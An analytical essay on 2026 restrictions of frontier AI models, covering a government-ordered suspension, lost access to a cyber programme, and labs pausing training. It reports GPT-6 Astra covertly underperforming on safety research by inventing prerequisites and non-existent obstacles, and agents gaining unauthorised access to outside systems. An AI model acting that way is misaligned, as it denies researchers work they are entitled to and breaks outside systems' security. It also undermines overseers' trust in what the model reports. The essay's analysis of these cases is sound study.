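Anthropic received the government's order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its more powerful relative, Mythos 5, at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Tech Brew's *Why the US gov forced Anthropic’s top models offline* reports that Anthropic claims it had 90 minutes to comply.

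CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic chose one because it could not be sure of complying otherwise. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the alternative as enforcing a nationality rule selectively across a shared cloud service. If a hospital's staff all use one account, for example, the developer cannot tell which of them hold American passports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality controls. Without such controls, a developer may respond to an order covering only some users by stopping the service for all of them.

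Fable 5 was unavailable for a little more than 18 days. News reports rounded this down to two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) or up to three (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

Not knowing how long a suspension would last mattered more to operators than its length. Suppose an operator loses $10,000 for each day its product is down, and switching to another model would take two days and cost $60,000. Switching immediately would cost $80,000 including downtime, so it is worthwhile if the suspension will last more than eight days. An operator that expects a three-day suspension will wait, and will lose $180,000 if it lasts 18 days.

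Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding, promised more details within 24 hours and said the company was working to restore access as soon as possible, without giving a date. Anthropic may well have believed this, but an operator could easily have taken it to mean that access would return within days.

The shutdown probably did less damage than the alarm suggested. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few operators can have rebuilt their products around it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The week Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's head of product management had put it 10 to 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8, which gives some idea of what customers lost by going back. The law firm Steptoe called the shutdown a preview of what could happen to a team that has standardised on one model, and concluded that firms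 should not let anything critical depend on a single tool or model.

That advice could be hard to follow, because an operator that wanted a second supplier of the newest models might find both suppliers under the control of the same government. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at President Trump's request, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

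### Whether the order was proportionate

Anthropic believed the order was based on a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

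Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which work in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release, and nobody had found a universal one. Anthropic planned to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and to catch successful attacks by monitoring. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every known safeguard has such weaknesses.

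The government never set out its case in comparable detail. According to Anthropic, officials gave only verbal evidence to support their letter. But their worry had some basis, since Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, and had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release. If someone had found a way round the safeguards within three days, officials could reasonably want access stopped while they checked the extent of the problem. Publishing the details might also have helped attackers.

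Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook's parent company, gave Anthropic independent support. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risks that other public models don't also pose. He also made the sweeping claim that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. His review supports Anthropic on the demonstrated flaws, but it does not establish what else the same technique might have unlocked.

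The order's scope is harder to defend. It let an American criminal use Fable 5 but not a Canadian nurse. If the safeguards were broken, they were broken for everyone. A temporary block on cybersecurity requests would have matched the stated danger more closely. Officials might have rejected a block because it would have depended on the same safeguards the government doubted, but they could have asked for it first and kept the option of a full stop.

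Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In early June, Trump had signed an executive order allowing the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary and officials were still working out the procedure. Operators therefore had no published standard for judging whether Fable 5 was likely to return.

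### The terms of return

Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages. On 27 June, Anthropic announced that the government had let a limited set of users regain access, MeriTalk reports. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after weeks of talks with the company about limiting cyber misuse.

Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved organisations, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

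When the suspension ended, Fable 5 also came back partly restricted. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reports that the model would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. An operator that had chosen Fable 5 for debugging might get the older model for part of the work. An operator that read only the headline about restored access could have moved its product back too soon.

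### Lost access to OpenAI's cyber programme

In August 2026 some approved users of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lost access to Daybreak Blue, a model they had been using through the programme without trouble. One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that support staff had confirmed a technical fault and asked for a new identity check. The user had held approval for more than a month, but the new check found them ineligible. Support could not restore the old result or change the new one.

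Another user reported the same problem, saying that access had worked the previous day but stopped on 19 August. These are the users' own accounts, and they do not show how many people the fault affected. The day before access stopped, OpenAI had announced stricter monitoring of its models because of their growing cyber capabilities, so a user who lost access without explanation could reasonably mistake the fault for a deliberate tightening.

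OpenAI's guidance is clearer about intentional removals. OpenAI says a revocation notice identifies the requirement the user no longer meets, such as having a hardware security key, and the user can then fix the problem and verify again. That procedure works badly when the company made the mistake. The first user had nothing to fix and lost an approval by following the instructions. A developer that removes access by mistake should be able to restore the earlier state without making the customer qualify again.

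### GPT-6 Astra's silent underperformance

In the last case, the model itself misbehaved. On 4 November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less work than it could on AI safety research without telling the user. thezvi quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. One project, on sabotage by models, was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

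OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair used the same underlying code, but staff changed the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. They then scored the work against a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

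IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the difference after OpenAI successively removed certain attempts from the results.

| Attempts counted | Difference in items completed |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without attempts whose written reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without attempts whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

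Most of the difference therefore came from attempts in which Astra neither refused openly nor wrote down a decision to hold back. Ethical doubt seems to be connected with the difference, but the last row does not prove that it was the cause, since removing the attempts that showed doubt may also have removed the most sensitive tasks.

In everyday use by OpenAI staff, Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, because Astra also underperformed in the tests without stating any such decision.

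OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. The company's simplest explanation was that Astra was too cautious, and telling it to be careful widened the performance gap by half. The gap also grew during RL training. One automated grader somewhat favoured silent underperformance over open refusal, though OpenAI could not establish that the grader was responsible. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, responded to the milder interpretation by saying that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help.

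An ordinary customer could hardly have discovered this alone. Telling a 10% completion rate from a 16% one with reasonable confidence takes about 490 checklist items of each kind, even if the items are independent. OpenAI's researchers could compare models and build matched tests.

According to IT之家, the behaviour was first noticed on 20 August, about two weeks before Astra's release. The detailed report came 11 weeks after that date. Customers had some warning. OpenAI's system card admitted that the company would probably miss covert underperformance, and Transformer reported in September that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" about it. Neither warning included the numbers a safety researcher would need to decide whether to recheck work done with Astra.

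In response, OpenAI developed new tests and monitors and investigated its training. The report itself was probably the most useful measure for operators, because it identified the type of work to check. Inc. Russia describes the risk that researchers will trust incomplete results or overlook data that the model has changed without telling them.

To a user, Astra's fault and Anthropic's hidden limit both look like an ordinary weak answer. This is another argument against hidden limits. If users know that a developer may secretly weaken answers, they may attribute a real fault to company policy and not report it. The developer then loses some of the reports it needs to detect misbehaviour.

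### What operators need to be told

To interpret a restriction, operators need notice of it, the reason for it, its scope, how long it may last, and something to use instead. How much of this they received varied from case to case.

| Case | Notice | Reason | Scope | Expected duration | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit on Fable 5 | In the system card, but not when it took effect | Preventing prohibited use | AI development; about 0.03% of traffic | None reported | None; the user got a weakened answer |
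| Visible limit on Fable 5 | With each flagged request | Given, including through the API | AI development | None reported | Opus 4.8 |
| Shutdown of 12 June | About 90 minutes for Anthropic | A suspected jailbreak, in Anthropic's understanding | Two models, all customers | "As soon as possible" | Anthropic's other models |
| OpenAI cyber programme | Apparently none | A technical fault, confirmed by support | Some approved accounts | None reported | None reported for the lost access |
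| Astra's underperformance | Detailed report after 11 weeks | Probably excessive caution | Mainly safety research | Unknown | Another model |

Advance notice is sometimes unwise because it gives an attacker time to exploit a weakness before the developer closes it. Giving notice at the time the restriction takes effect is much easier to justify. Anthropic was right that people can learn about a visible safeguard by testing it, but it could tell users that it had limited a request without revealing how it detected the subject. Some risk of probing remains, but for most products it is smaller than the harm from answers that users can't trust.

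The reason for a restriction determines what the operator should do. If the developer has found a fault in the model, the operator may need to check work the model has already done. A suspected jailbreak doesn't cast doubt on past answers, and a mistaken revocation calls for a quick correction. A developer that doesn't yet know the cause can say so, which is more useful than a vague reference to maintenance.

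A developer announcing a restriction should say which platforms and features it affects, as well as which models. In July, an operator needed to know that Fable 5 had returned on Anthropic's API but not yet on Amazon's, and that some debugging requests would go elsewhere. A developer that cannot say when a restriction will end can say what must happen before it restores access and when it will next report. In June, even "we will not restore access before Monday" would have helped an operator decide whether to switch.

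The right fallback depends on which fault the operator needs to avoid. Switching from Astra to Sol would avoid the gap on safety research, but Sol is the model that attacked decoy systems in OpenAI's tests. An operator whose agent has access to important computers might be safer keeping Astra and checking its work.

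## Does one developer's restraint move its rivals?

A developer that sees a competitor slow down has to decide whether to slow down too or use the time to get ahead. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all held back some work or some release, but the dates suggest that the companies influenced what their rivals said more than what those rivals did.

### Reactions to OpenAI's August pause

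On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some RL training and still had its largest planned run on hold. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presented this as a standoff that OpenAI had lost, though it noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

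Others viewed the pause more favorably. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that it was a positive sign and could guide later decisions. She takes "pacing" to mean that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate and thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. The company's head of safety systems and several other senior staff had recently left.

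OpenAI's explanation left room for all these readings. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told TIME the decision was not about one incident. He said OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than expected. If OpenAI was responding to a single break-in, a rival that had not suffered one could carry on, but if misalignment comes with greater capability, every leading developer probably has the same problem. Altman pointed to the wider problem, but eWeek still called the break-in the trigger.

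Nick Moës, executive director of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argued that a pause would last only if it covered the whole industry. If OpenAI kept slowing down while its rivals did not, he said, it risked being "replaced by Anthropic". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, agreed that a company weakens its position by slowing down voluntarily. Accepting that disadvantage should make a pause more convincing, but he added that outsiders always find it hard to tell whether a developer is sincere.

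Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow behind a safety car and may not overtake. He conceded that AI developers had no such formal agreement. Drivers accept the flag because it applies to everyone, whereas OpenAI had slowed only itself.

### Anthropic's undisclosed pause

Anthropic had already stopped some of its own work when Moës named it as the company that might overtake OpenAI. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, starting on 23 July. It had also briefly stopped its in-house tests and, for several weeks, paused higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models train.

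Anthropic paused some AI training after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By the end of August it had resumed most RL training, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work.

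Anthropic's statement of 14 August may still have been literally true. The company had argued that advances in its models' capabilities did not require a pause, and it could believe that while repairing its test environments. But someone who read the statement in August would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was carrying on as usual.

The disclosure also leaves it unclear whether OpenAI paused RL first, because neither company gave exact dates. OpenAI was the first to announce a pause, probably after its own two-week pause had ended.

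| Step | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations | 23 July | 31 August |
| OpenAI pauses some RL training for two weeks | Probably between 20 July and 6 August | 18 August |
| OpenAI restarts frontier training | 1 October | 23 October |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | By 26 October | 26 October in a share prospectus, 30 November in an essay |

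### What a quiet response signals

Outsiders learn nothing from a secret pause while it stays secret. Once they find out, it can be better evidence of resolve than a public one. In the earlier example, a mild usage cap left a resolved developer 1 worse off and an unresolved one 2 worse off, so both would impose it publicly to be believed. Suppose instead that neither expects anyone to find out, and that the resolved developer values the repair itself at 3 while the unresolved one doesn't value it at all. The resolved developer would gain 2 overall and the unresolved one would lose 2, so only the resolved developer would impose the cap.

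This reasoning helps Anthropic only if the company did not expect to publicise its pause, and outsiders can't know that. It disclosed the pause 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, when not having paused was becoming awkward. Outsiders also had to rely on Anthropic for the dates, although it said that METR would review the incidents independently. And a company that decides later what to reveal can leave out the pauses that make it look bad.

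Staying silent about a slowdown also hurts others. A developer deciding whether it can risk slowing down would want to know that a competitor already has. In August, people publicly debating OpenAI's pause assumed that it was acting alone, which made the pause look riskier than it was.

OpenAI took 22 days to disclose its autumn restart, going by the dates The Straits Times reported. During that time, a rival acting on the outdated belief that OpenAI was still paused might have felt less pressure to hurry or seen a chance to get ahead.

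### The staff letter

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter to the US government, appeared in the last week of July. It asked for an international effort to build the tools for a later slowdown, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures soon after publication and reproduced a breakdown by company from the evening of 28 July. Its percentages are approximate because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

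| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Endorsing it was easy, because the letter committed neither company to stop anything, and OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

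Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that followed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes the commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter. The letter cannot have caused the earliest steps, because OpenAI began restricting its research runs on 20 July and Anthropic halted outside evaluations on 23 July, days before the letter appeared. It may have encouraged the companies to keep the restrictions longer or to talk about them.

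### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei had considered the 2023 letter calling for a pause premature. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he said he changed his mind because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. By his own account, then, a rival's failure influenced him, but he did not cite a rival's restraint as a reason.

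*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

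The speed of the agreement is weak evidence that Amodei persuaded anyone, because the leaders' public positions were already close and writing a supportive post requires almost no sacrifice. By 17 July, before OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role.

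OpenAI gave up more on 28 September, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so it lost a launch as well as admitting a fault.

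Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google could hardly have planned a restricted release in two days, so it probably decided before the announcement, though it could still have adjusted how it explained the decision.

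Between these two announcements, on 29 September, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The companies' restraint had not persuaded him to slow the industry, and it may have made a voluntary accord look sufficient. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

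### Releases and delays in the autumn

The developers kept releasing models after they had agreed to pace themselves. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable source, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. These launches might have come sooner without the agreement, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

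On 30 November, Amodei announced a more expensive step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer.

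He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time. In October, Amodei had also estimated that withholding Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

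If he is right, Moës was correct that a developer loses part of its lead by showing restraint. But no rival replaced Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing in history.

Amodei believes that good practices spread through recruitment. When someone joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

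The method could work even on a rival that does not care about safety, because the rival still needs staff. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race by competing at the front of it, when it could set an example from second place. The method would work less well at companies where fewer employees care about pacing. Going by the letter's signatures, Google may be one such company, though the signatures may also reflect how hard the organisers campaigned at each company.

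Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its proposal for industry-wide capability thresholds. The same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. An insincere company might well ask for a law that hurts its competitors more than itself, so the request alone proves little about its motives. But according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier developers, which weakens the objection about start-ups.

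Tech Trenches raises a stronger objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, but it still believes that Anthropic postponed something. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the prospectus is better evidence than the essay, although it doesn't show whether Anthropic chose the right standard for starting again.

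### Imitation, shared faults and outside pressure

Four developers held something back within about ten weeks. Something probably connected their decisions, though the clustering alone does not show what. If each had an independent 20% chance of holding something back in that period, the chance of all four doing so would be about 1 in 600. The 20% is invented, but any modest figure gives a similar result.

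Imitation explains what the companies said better than it explains when they stopped work. Anthropic halted its outside evaluations 26 days before OpenAI announced its RL pause, so it was not copying that announcement. It could have been copying OpenAI's first restrictions in July, since OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack two days before Anthropic's halt. Anthropic's disclosure clearly came after OpenAI's August announcement, as did its promise of a METR review like the one OpenAI had already commissioned. The companies' public endorsements of pacing also followed one another within hours.

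Shared faults explain the summer pauses better than one developer's influence on another. The Verge reported, according to eWeek, that an industry-wide review prompted by the Hugging Face attack found similar episodes involving Anthropic's and Meta's models. Nolan finds Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts much alike. Anthropic's Mythos 5 kept treating the live internet as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was real, and was willing to do harm to finish its task. Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's agents had been trying to get a high score. Both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments.

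On this account, one company's failure still affected its rivals because it led them to check their own models for the same fault. Shared faults do less to explain Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei says was not caused by any incident.

Pressure from investors is harder to assess. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public, and that they seemed to be competing to look careful about safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. A company about to go public has reason to avoid a disaster, but also to show growth. Google's parent company and Meta were already publicly traded, so plans to go public cannot explain their restraint.

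It is unclear how much, if at all, the market rewarded Anthropic for caution after Amodei's second essay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the company's shares rose more than 10% that day, after falling the week before. But an index provider was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy.

The companies also faced outside pressure from politics. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in November's midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, which gave the companies a reason to propose rules they could accept. The elections came too late to explain the summer pauses, but by summer the companies already faced a voluntary federal review of new models.

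Pressure also came from inside the companies. Shortly before Amodei's second essay, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei confirmed part of that report.

In the summer, OpenAI's failure most likely led other developers to find similar faults, which led them to stop some work. Imitation and outside pressure are both plausible explanations for the autumn's endorsements and delays, and the dates cannot distinguish between them because either would produce a run of similar announcements. A clearer test would be a case where a developer found no such fault in its own models but still slowed down after a rival did. Outsiders would need to know when the developer made that decision and what it knew at the time. Independent evaluators working inside the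 company could record both.
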